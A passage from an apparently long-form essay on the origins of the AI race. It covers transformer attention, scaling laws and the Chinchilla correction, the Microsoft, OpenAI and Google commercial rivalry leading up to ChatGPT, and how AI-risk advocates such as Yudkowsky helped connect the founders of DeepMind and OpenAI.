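3. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. It adds the values together in proportion to those weights, and the result becomes the word's new representation.

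In the sentence "The cup fell off the shelf and it broke", the scores for the word "it" might be 2 for "cup", 1 for "shelf" and 0 for "fell". If we ignore the other words, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new representation of "it" consists mostly of information about the cup. Training sets the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values, so nobody has to program a rule about pronouns.

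The operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values for every word, d is the length of each query, and softmax converts the scores into weights. Because the tables cover the whole sentence, a GPU can process all the words at once. The original transformer ran eight of these operations in parallel in each layer, with six layers in the part that reads the input and six in the part that writes the output. The layers run one after another, but the number of steps no longer grows with the length of the text.

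This helps most in training, when the complete text is already available. The network can predict every word of a passage at once, as long as a mask hides the words that come later. A passage of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models work with) gives about a thousand practice predictions in a single pass. The model still writes new text one token at a time. But attention compares every word with every other, so a passage twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

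Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. The model set a single-model record in English-to-French translation and slightly beat the best earlier combination of several models, using about a fiftieth of the training compute. The transformer reduced the compute needed for training and made much larger models practical, because a lab could now train a single model on many chips at once.

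### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI and Google both took up the design in 2018. Each of the models below is a transformer.

| Model | Maker and year | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI, 2018 | 117 million | About 7,000 unpublished books |
| BERT (largest version) | Google, 2018 | 340 million | Books and Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages |
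| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web |

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-1 to predict the next word, then trained it briefly on labelled examples of each task, such as answering questions. The first stage, called pretraining, needs no labels, so it can use almost any text. GPT-1 beat the best earlier systems on nine of twelve tasks, most of which had previously needed a specially designed model.

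Google's BERT followed four months later. Google trained it to fill in words hidden from a passage, using the words on both sides. This makes BERT poor at writing but very good at classifying text and finding answers in it. Google soon used it in its search engine, and Microsoft had trouble reproducing it. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook, credits BERT's success with starting a "gold rush" towards ever larger language models. If so, Google had as much to do with the move to larger models as OpenAI did.

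GPT-2 used nearly the same design as GPT-1 but had about thirteen times as many parameters. OpenAI collected its training text by following links that Reddit users had posted and other users had approved. GPT-2 could attempt translation and summarising without extra training, though often badly, and its paragraphs were coherent enough that OpenAI released it in stages.

The jump to GPT-3 was far bigger. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Ziegler and colleagues, 2020) reports that it had ten times as many parameters as any earlier non-sparse language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every word. The main finding was that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. For example, given three English words with their French translations, it could translate a fourth. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes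 that this ability was mostly absent in GPT-2. GPT-3 beat systems trained on many thousands of examples on some tasks but fell short on others, including two well-known tests of language understanding and reading comprehension.

GPT-3 was the best evidence yet for the scaling account. OpenAI had taken a design it already understood and made it more than a hundred times larger, and the resulting model had a useful ability that it had not been directly trained for. By then, some of the same researchers had also worked out how much improvement to expect from each increase in size.

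### The scaling law of 2020

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) appeared in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, and all ten of its authors also worked on GPT-3. It reported measurements from a large set of transformers, which ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that only convert tokens into numbers.

They measured the loss, the penalty for giving the right next token a low probability. When a model had plenty of text and training time, its loss followed a simple formula:

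L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss and N is the number of parameters. The first constant depends on how the researchers split text into tokens, so the exponent is the important part. Loss is proportional to N to the power of minus 0.076. Similar formulas held for the amount of text and the amount of compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. The loss of a model with 6 layers was within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48.

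Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2 to the power of −0.076, or 0.95, a reduction of 5 per cent. A tenfold increase reduces it by 16 per cent. To halve the loss, a lab would need about 9,000 times as many parameters. The improvement is dependable, but each further step requires a far larger increase in parameters than the last.

These small percentages can add up to much better predictions. If the formula held all the way from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's, and there was always enough training text, the loss would fall from about 2.30 to 1.60, which is like raising the typical probability of the right token from 10 per cent to 20 per cent. Nobody could be sure in advance that the formula would hold, because the largest model that Kaplan and colleagues had measured was about the size of GPT-2, and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger.

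The same paper gives a way to estimate what GPT-3 cost in compute. Running a token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, which makes six in total. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, gives the training text as 300 billion tokens. So:

6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

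This is nearly 14,000 times what Vaswani and colleagues reported for their larger transformer three years earlier. If a GPU of the time sustained 30 trillion operations a second, which is a rough assumption, a thousand of them would have needed about four months.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text, and recommended putting most of it into model size. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model about five times larger and using only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces GPT-3 and similar models to this advice, which is easy to believe because the GPT-3 paper and Kaplan's share authors.

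"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that the curve must eventually flatten, because language is partly unpredictable and the loss can never reach zero. The paper's own formulas contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, though it warned that this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3,600 petaflop/s-days, so within months OpenAI was close to the range where the paper had suggested its law might fail.

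### The Chinchilla correction

In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the earlier advice about text, although the curve still held. They reported on more than 400 training runs and concluded that a lab should increase parameters and text in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, both should grow by a factor of about 3.2.

DeepMind tested this by training a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The training used about as much compute as the company's earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on most tests, although it was much smaller than either.

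Part of the error came from how Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments. Labs normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model as its training nears the end, and this final phase lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues estimated how shorter runs would perform from measurements taken midway through long ones. A run planned to be short would have completed the final phase and reached a lower loss. Their method therefore made training on a modest amount of text look less effective than it was, and Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this contributed to the advice to favour larger models.

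Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 on fewer than two. At Chinchilla's ratio, the compute used for GPT-3 would have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. GPT-3 had more than three times that many parameters. Models still improved predictably with compute, as the scaling account holds. But parameter counts became a poor way to tell which lab was ahead, and the comparison showed that a lab could waste a lot of money by trusting a published formula.

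### Where scaling stands in 2026

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 described pretraining, which was then nearly all of a model's training. Labs now add long stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on one index of capability and o3 scored 149, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the gap.

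Pretraining has nevertheless sped up. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which labs had rarely disclosed, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The record shows how well each model predicts computer code that OpenAI wrote and kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability given to the right next token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model at 0.76.

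METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined the 13 released models on the chart. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Under a power law, if compute grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall by a little less each year, so either compute grew much faster or the methods improved.

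OpenAI's chart can't show which explanation is right. It shows when each model appeared but not how much compute went into it, as Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied all the delayed improvements at once, which would fit the flat stretch in the record. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-5.2's pretraining was barely better than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it.

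The quality of the training text matters as well as the amount. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text improved the models as much as a twelvefold increase in compute would have, while better model design and training methods matched a 3.7-fold increase. They used far less compute than a frontier lab would, so the proportions may differ for the largest models.

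Predictions that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains were wrong. But "bigger is better" was a simplification even in 2020, and it is an even less complete description of how models improve today.

### From predictable returns to a race

A lab can use a scaling law to estimate what an improvement will cost, but the lab still needs a reason to pay for it.

The scaling law of 2020 gives most labs a reason to wait. Under that law, a lab that uses a tenth of the leader's compute gets a loss only 12 per cent higher. Prices also fall over time, and Patel and Han's results suggest that a lab could have waited six years and reached the same ability with a small fraction of the compute. A lab with no competitors and no urgent use for the model would do well to wait, or to let someone else pay for the first one and copy it. Paying the full price early makes sense only if the lab gains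 something by being first, such as customers, a lead over a feared rival or AGI itself. These motives all come from the other accounts of the race.

Defenders of the scaling account can answer that a small difference in loss may make a large difference in practice. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvement in the loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples is one such change. If a 12 per cent difference in loss separates a curiosity from a product, no lab will want to fall behind. I think this is the account's best argument, but labs could predict only the loss from the curve, not which abilities would come with it, so the decision to spend still depended on belief. Even in 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, could say of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear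 at which level.

Not all labs with the same evidence believed it. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found predictable returns to scale in several kinds of neural network, including language models. Kaplan and colleagues cite that work as perhaps the closest to their own. Baidu had been rich enough to bid for Hinton's team in 2012, but it did not build the first model like GPT-3. Neither did Google, which had invented the transformer and, if Sutskever's estimate was even roughly right, already owned far more GPUs in 2017 than GPT-3 would need. Andrews concedes that most of the industry failed to act on the published evidence. He attributes this to inattention, but the evidence may also not have been enough on its own.

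Cost further limited who could act on the scaling law. University researchers could read the scaling papers but could not afford a thousand GPUs for four months. Only organisations that were already rich, or could persuade someone rich to back them, could take part. OpenAI was in the second group in 2017.

Scaling made a race more likely once two or more labs had the money to train larger models and believed those models would be better. Each lab could roughly estimate how good a competitor's next model would be from the competitor's budget, and start spending before that model came out. Investors could also treat a larger model as closer to an engineering project than a gamble. Scaling therefore explains why the labs competed by building ever larger language models and why the competition became so expensive, but not why OpenAI's founders were already trying to outdo DeepMind in 2015.

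Labs could also use the same predictability to slow down together. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses because he wanted labs to adopt common limits, though he acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Under his proposal, no lab would train past a given level of loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan (2026) answered within two weeks by publishing Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in a limit based on loss alone. As Lorica summarises the objection, labs that could not improve their pretraining would have a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, and could spend the pause looking for better ways to train.

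## The commercial account: Microsoft, Google and the launch of ChatGPT

The commercial account treats the race as competition between large companies over web search, office software and cloud computing (renting out the computers in a company's data centres), markets they already held or wanted. On this view, the contest became serious only when fear of losing customers to one another, rather than debate about AGI, led Microsoft, Google and Amazon to pay for large models. In an early version of this account, *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I*, Kahn (2020) wrote that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had taken it into an "arms race" with Alphabet, and that the result might decide which company was the world's most valuable in twenty years.

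Two lawsuits have made many of Microsoft's internal emails public, so this account is easier to check than the others. In those emails, Microsoft's executives worry first about Amazon and later about Google.

### Cheap computing, 2015 to 2018

Within hours of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, noticed Amazon Web Services (AWS) among the donors. "Did we get called to participate?" he asked his team. Microsoft was trying to catch up with AWS through its cloud service, Azure. GeekWire, a Seattle technology site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, also found a Microsoft slide deck listing OpenAI's terms with Amazon, which were $50 million of computing for $10 million under a contract due for renewal in September 2016.

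Microsoft offered a little more. Its draft terms that September gave OpenAI $60 million of compute, at list prices, for $10 million over three years. In exchange, OpenAI would evaluate Microsoft's software and "evangelize" Azure to other developers. Musk told Altman that this made him feel "nauseous", and Altman answered that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. Within days Microsoft accepted weaker terms, under which OpenAI would make a good-faith effort at its own discretion and either side could leave at any time, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Nadella testified in May 2026 that the early discounts were a loss leader that Microsoft hoped would bring a marketing benefit, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

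Microsoft would pay only so much for publicity. In August 2017 Altman asked Nadella for enough computing to take on the full five-a-side version of Dota 2. He estimated the cost at about $300 million at list prices and said OpenAI could fund only some of it. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, wrote that he would not "take a complete bath to do it", and Microsoft declined. OpenAI's founders had set out to counter Google, but OpenAI took the Dota project there.

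The following January, Microsoft's executives discussed whether OpenAI was worth supporting. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that it treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no sign of an imminent breakthrough. The best argument for continuing was the risk of losing OpenAI to Amazon. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* quotes Eric Horvitz, another senior researcher, whose worst case was that OpenAI would move to AWS and then produce "some big new innovation that is shared with our competition". Competition in cloud computing was already affecting Microsoft's decisions, but it justified a discount of $50 million, not several hundred million.

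### Scott's email of 12 June 2019

Seventeen months later, a language model from Google had changed Scott's mind. In an email to Nadella and Bill Gates, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), he wrote that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain competed at games. The labs had since applied the computing systems built for games to language, and Microsoft could not easily copy the results.

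Scott's example was BERT-large, Google's 340-million-parameter model of 2018. Google had published the design, yet Microsoft needed about six months to train its own version because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had had the model for at least six months before that, so by Scott's reckoning it had a year to put BERT into its products and move on to bigger models.

Scott could already see the effect on customers. Google had just improved by 10 percentage points on one of Microsoft's measures of how well rival search engines answered questions, and he thought Gmail's autocomplete was getting "scarily good". Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had clever researchers, but its core deep-learning group was very small. He judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

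Nadella replied the same day, copying in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. He called it a "very good email" that explained "why I want us to do this" and why Microsoft would make sure its infrastructure staff delivered.

The email meets the test of a race more directly than any other document in the dispute. Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, named a competitor, described what it had done and gave that as a reason to spend, and the chief executive agreed in writing. Neither Musk nor OpenAI selected the email for publication. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, reports that it came to light through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott was arguing for an investment, which gave him some reason to make the gap sound wide, and the court's copy has long redactions that may hide other motives. But he had no obvious reason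 to invent the six months spent on BERT, which was an embarrassing admission about his own company.

Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own models. Hood, whose concern was Azure, wrote in July that OpenAI's cap on investors' profits was too high to be much of a constraint, but that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it computing than from any capped return. Nadella and Scott prevailed. They had concluded that OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

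### The first billion and the sale of GPT-3

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the $1 billion investment on 22 July 2019. Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI. It also supplied 85 per cent of the outside partners' money. Major decisions needed a majority of votes weighted by contribution, so Microsoft could veto a merger or a change of structure. OpenAI got the money and a promise of specially built supercomputers, and kept the right to sell its own technology. Kahn pointed out at the time that some of the investment would return to Microsoft as payment for Azure.

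OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of capital for computing. The most obvious way to raise it was to build a product, but that "would mean changing our focus", so OpenAI planned to license its technology to Microsoft instead.

OpenAI had a product less than a year later. In May 2020 Microsoft said it had built one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers exclusively for OpenAI, and the GPT-3 paper followed in under two weeks, according to TechTalks. On 11 June OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends text to OpenAI's computers and receives the model's continuation, without the customer ever getting a copy of the model. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) described commercial products as one way to "make sure we have enough funding to succeed". It also argued that an API would let it cut off users who misused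 the model, and that few outsiders could afford to run such a large model. In September it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products.

Microsoft's second investment in OpenAI, of up to $2 billion, closed in March 2021, and the companies kept it quiet until 2023. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people mentioned most often in 2022 was $100 million of revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted to see that revenue before they put in as much as $10 billion more. The definition of a race requires a response to a rival, and this demand came from an investor. But even before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI was under pressure to sell something.

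### Why Google kept its chatbots to itself

Google had a capable chatbot years before OpenAI released one. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started it as a side project called Meena. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, later joined him, and the team renamed it LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. The two men pressed Google to give outside researchers access, then to build it into Google's voice assistant, then to offer a public demonstration. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Fox Business, recounts what happened.

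Executives refused the requests, at least once on the grounds that the chatbot did not meet the safety and fairness standards Google had adopted in 2018. They had reasons to be nervous. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher, said Google had fired her over a paper on the risks of such models, which Google denied. In 2022 Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had told the public that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine says Google had considered releasing a version that May but dropped the idea when his conclusions caused a stir inside the company. De Freitas and Shazeer had already left in late 2021 to start their own chatbot company, although Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had personally asked them to stay.

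Google also had more to lose than its competitors. Search brought in $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022, about 60 per cent of its revenue, according to Fortune China (2023). Google had more than 90 per cent of the world's search market and Bing about 3 per cent. On those figures, each percentage point was worth roughly $1.7 billion a year. A chatbot could damage the business by giving wrong answers, but good answers might also leave people with fewer reasons to click on advertisements. Microsoft could gain a lot from disrupting search and had little to lose, because Bing was so small.

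Google's spokesman said the reason was that a research prototype was a long way from a reliable product. Three years after ChatGPT, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was blunter. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Brin (2025) told a Stanford audience that the company had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He also said it had "underinvested" and had not taken the transformer seriously enough to pay for the computing to scale it up. Brin was admitting his own company's mistakes, so his account deserves some weight. It also helps to explain why Google, which had so many GPUs, was not the first to build a model like GPT-3.

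### 30 November 2022

OpenAI did not expect much from ChatGPT. According to a report quoted by Willison (2025), it had been trying other ways to use its newest model, but changed course in November when those failed to catch on inside the company. It gave an existing model a chat window and called the result a research preview. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch. Others bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

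ChatGPT had a million users within five days and 100 million within two months, faster than any consumer application before it. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, later said he had expected a following but not "this level of mainstream popularity". In January Altman texted Nadella that OpenAI had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Nadella asked when OpenAI would start charging and said sooner was better. OpenAI began selling a $20-a-month subscription on 1 February 2023.

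If ChatGPT's success surprised OpenAI, the company is unlikely to have planned it as an attack on Google's search business. It may have been responding to Anthropic, a smaller rival. According to a Business Insider article summarised by the news aggregator Briefly, rumours about an Anthropic chatbot pushed OpenAI to release its own in a hurry. If so, fear of Anthropic's plans set off the busiest phase of the race, about four months before Anthropic released Claude. The evidence is weak, however, and the accounts Willison collects give other reasons for the timing.

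### The responses

Google reacted within weeks. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity by holding back LaMDA. Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reports. That same month, the New York Times reported that management had declared a "code red". According to 9to5Google's summary of the report, *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*, Pichai reassigned teams across the company to build AI products in time for a conference expected in May. Pichai later said he had not used the phrase himself, though he did not deny that someone had. He also brought Page and Brin back for several meetings on how to overtake ChatGPT, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*.

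Microsoft announced its third investment in OpenAI, of $10 billion, in January 2023. The two companies had been negotiating since the previous summer, so ChatGPT did not cause the investment, but its popularity made the price easier to defend. Microsoft's planners were aiming for a return of $92 billion, according to a document shown in court (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment*, 2026).

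On 6 February Google announced a chatbot called Bard, based partly on LaMDA. The next day Microsoft presented a new Bing that used OpenAI's technology. Nadella told The Verge that he hoped Google would come out and show it could dance, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." He was promoting a product, so the boast is weak evidence of why Microsoft had built it, but it was a fair description of Google's behaviour. Google later admitted that it had wanted to get Bard to testers even though it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement.

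In its hurry, Google released promotional material in which Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, the day Google was presenting its AI search features in Paris. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8 per cent in a day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, but Microsoft had no search monopoly for investors to worry about. At a meeting on 2 March, Google's staff questioned Pichai about the company's plans after what Mollman (2023) calls a "demoralizing" demonstration.

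Dean had stated the cause most clearly in February, when he told Google's researchers to stop sharing their work freely outside the company. They had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. He said OpenAI had kept up by reading Google's papers, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. In April the New York Times reported that Samsung might make Bing the default search engine on its phones instead of renewing a Google contract worth about $3 billion a year. Fortune (2023) describes Google as "blindsided".

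Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind on 20 April 2023 and put Hassabis in charge. The documentary evidence that ChatGPT prompted this move is weaker. Pichai promised faster progress in his announcement but did not name a competitor, and Google had older reasons for a merger. Sutskever had heard in 2017 that Google Brain used up DeepMind's share of the computers when it ran its neural networks. But the timing is unlikely to have been a coincidence, because the two groups had worked separately for nine years and Google combined them less than five months after ChatGPT's launch, during a company-wide effort to catch up.

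Meta was already following OpenAI before ChatGPT. In May 2022 it released OPT, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3, and presented the two as comparable. In February 2023 it released the first Llama model, and Zuckerberg created a product group for generative AI. He did not cite a rival as the reason when he announced the group. Meta could well have released Llama without ChatGPT, but a new group reporting to the top of the company looks more like a response to it.

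Musk's reasons for starting xAI were partly commercial and partly personal. In February 2023 the press reported that he was planning an alternative to ChatGPT, which he considered too "woke", and he incorporated xAI the next month. He testified in 2026 that Microsoft's $10 billion convinced him OpenAI was straying, as Quartz (2026) reports. He was clearly responding to OpenAI, but he had no search or cloud business to protect, so the commercial account explains his decision less well than it explains Google's.

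### From reaction to race

By February 2023 Microsoft and Google were each responding to the other, which meets the test of a race. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI because of Google's lead in language models, and Google then reassigned staff and rushed out a product in response to what Microsoft and OpenAI had built with the money.

Evidence that OpenAI was reacting to Google took longer to appear than evidence of the reverse. OpenAI had measured itself against Google's hardware in 2017, but the recorded reactions from the first months after ChatGPT's launch are mostly Google's. That changed as Google's Gemini models improved. On 2 December 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Altman had declared a "code red", as Google had three years earlier. According to the Wall Street Journal, he told employees to delay other projects, including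 advertising, and work on improving ChatGPT. By then, each company was publicly known to have changed its plans because of the other.

Under a 2016 deal, OpenAI was to pay Microsoft $10 million over three years. In October 2025 it committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services, 25,000 times as much. In the same agreement Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud work and took a 27 per cent stake in OpenAI, which was valued at $500 billion, making the stake worth about $135 billion on paper. Six days later OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS, the supplier Microsoft had displaced nine years earlier. OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, which is still small compared with its commitments. A Microsoft executive told the court in May 2026 that the partnership had so far brought his company about $9.5 billion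 in revenue.

Its competitors' budgets have grown too. Alphabet's capital spending, most of which goes on servers and data centres, was about $31 billion in 2022 and $91 billion in 2025. In February 2026 it forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for the year. Meta spent $72 billion in 2025 and forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. These totals overstate the cost of the race, because the same data centres also run search, video, advertising and, in Alphabet's case, other companies' software.

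### Did the money follow the technology?

A company fears losing a market to a technology only when the technology appears to work, so someone has to build it before that fear can arise. Microsoft's executives had the same rivals in January 2018 as in June 2019. In between, Google built BERT and OpenAI built GPT-2, and neither project depended on Microsoft investing out of fear. Google had LaMDA and a search business to defend for years, but it hurried only after the public had seen ChatGPT. On this objection, the commercial account describes how a race that others had started became bigger, but it does not explain why OpenAI's founders wanted to beat DeepMind in 2015, when they had no market to protect.

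Defenders of the account can reply that the technology would have stayed small without the companies' money. OpenAI had outgrown its donors by 2017, when Altman asked for $300 million of computing. Musk, its most prominent backer, gave at least $38 million in total. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on computers provided by Microsoft, according to the GPT-3 paper. Nadella told the jury that other potential investors had passed on OpenAI when Microsoft took the risk.

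The reply is weaker for GPT-3 than for later systems. A thousand GPUs running for four months is about 3 million GPU-hours, so at an assumed $2 an hour, the final training run would have cost roughly $6 million. Donors could have covered that, though the staff and failed experiments would have cost a good deal more. Microsoft was also not the only possible supplier, since Amazon and Google had both provided OpenAI with computing before 2019. Donations could not have paid for the next stage. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and by early 2023 OpenAI was also running ChatGPT for 100 million people, most of whom paid nothing.

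## The account that blames people worried about AI risk

Companies with markets to protect made the race expensive, but other people founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A fourth account, which starts with those founders, is that the people who warned most about advanced AI also gave the labs ideas, introductions, early money and staff. Anyone who argues that a machine could outthink humanity is also arguing that its builder will be enormously powerful, and some ambitious listeners will want to build it first.

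Altman endorsed much of this on Twitter on 3 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, has warned for some two decades that a superintelligent machine could kill everyone. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman seems to have been teasing a critic, so the tweet is weak evidence by itself. But he would know how OpenAI began, and other sources cover the claim about DeepMind.

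### DeepMind's first investors

Yudkowsky's institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel helped to fund. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes a nervous Hassabis speaking about ways of building AGI at a San Francisco conference in August 2010. According to a Substack *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Legg had brought him to the summit while he and Hassabis were looking for money. Legg introduced him to Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel, who invested.

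The evidence for this link is good. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, also places the meeting with Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference. Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026) notes that Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours. Hassabis has no obvious reason to exaggerate Yudkowsky's role.

The introduction probably mattered, because few investors wanted to fund AGI in 2010. The LessWrong *Book review* reports that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he thought it too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. But Legg and Hassabis already wanted to build AGI when they met Yudkowsky, so he only helped them find money. Thiel also doesn't seem to have shared Yudkowsky's fears for long. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is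 Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports a lecture in which he said the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a leading funder of AI safety research, also invested in DeepMind. He says his fund joined only the second and third rounds, though some accounts describe him as one of the company's first backers. By his account, the fund ended up with about 1 per cent of DeepMind, which was worth $4 million to $6.5 million at the reported sale price. DeepMind could probably have raised the money from other investors.

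### "Superintelligence" and Puerto Rico

In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. The book argues that an AI far more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with ours, and that people might be unable to stop it. It also argues that the first project to build such an AI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Bostrom made this point to urge care, but a founder could conclude from it that they should hurry.

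Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015. In a second post, he thanked Dario Amodei for reading drafts, along with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, and Holden Karnofsky, who would soon direct the foundation Open Philanthropy. Less than three months later, Altman proposed a new lab to Musk. These statements date from the time, so they are solid evidence that both men knew the arguments before they founded OpenAI, but they don't show how much the arguments influenced them compared with the fear of Google.

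The Future of Life Institute, a charity co-founded by Tallinn, brought together people worried about AI risk and people building AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Musk, Sutskever, Christiano, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and all three founders of DeepMind attended. The meeting led to an open letter calling for research into making AI safe and beneficial, and Musk gave $10 million to fund such research.

Yudkowsky thinks the conference also led to something worse, the founding of OpenAI. On the *Bankless* podcast in 2023, he recalled hoping that Musk's presence meant powerful people had finally noticed the danger. Instead, he said, "what came out of that conference, well, was OpenAI". The documents support him only in part. Musk and Sutskever both attended, but Altman, who proposed the lab in May 2015, is not on the list of attendees, and his first emails to Musk mention Google and not the conference.

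### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

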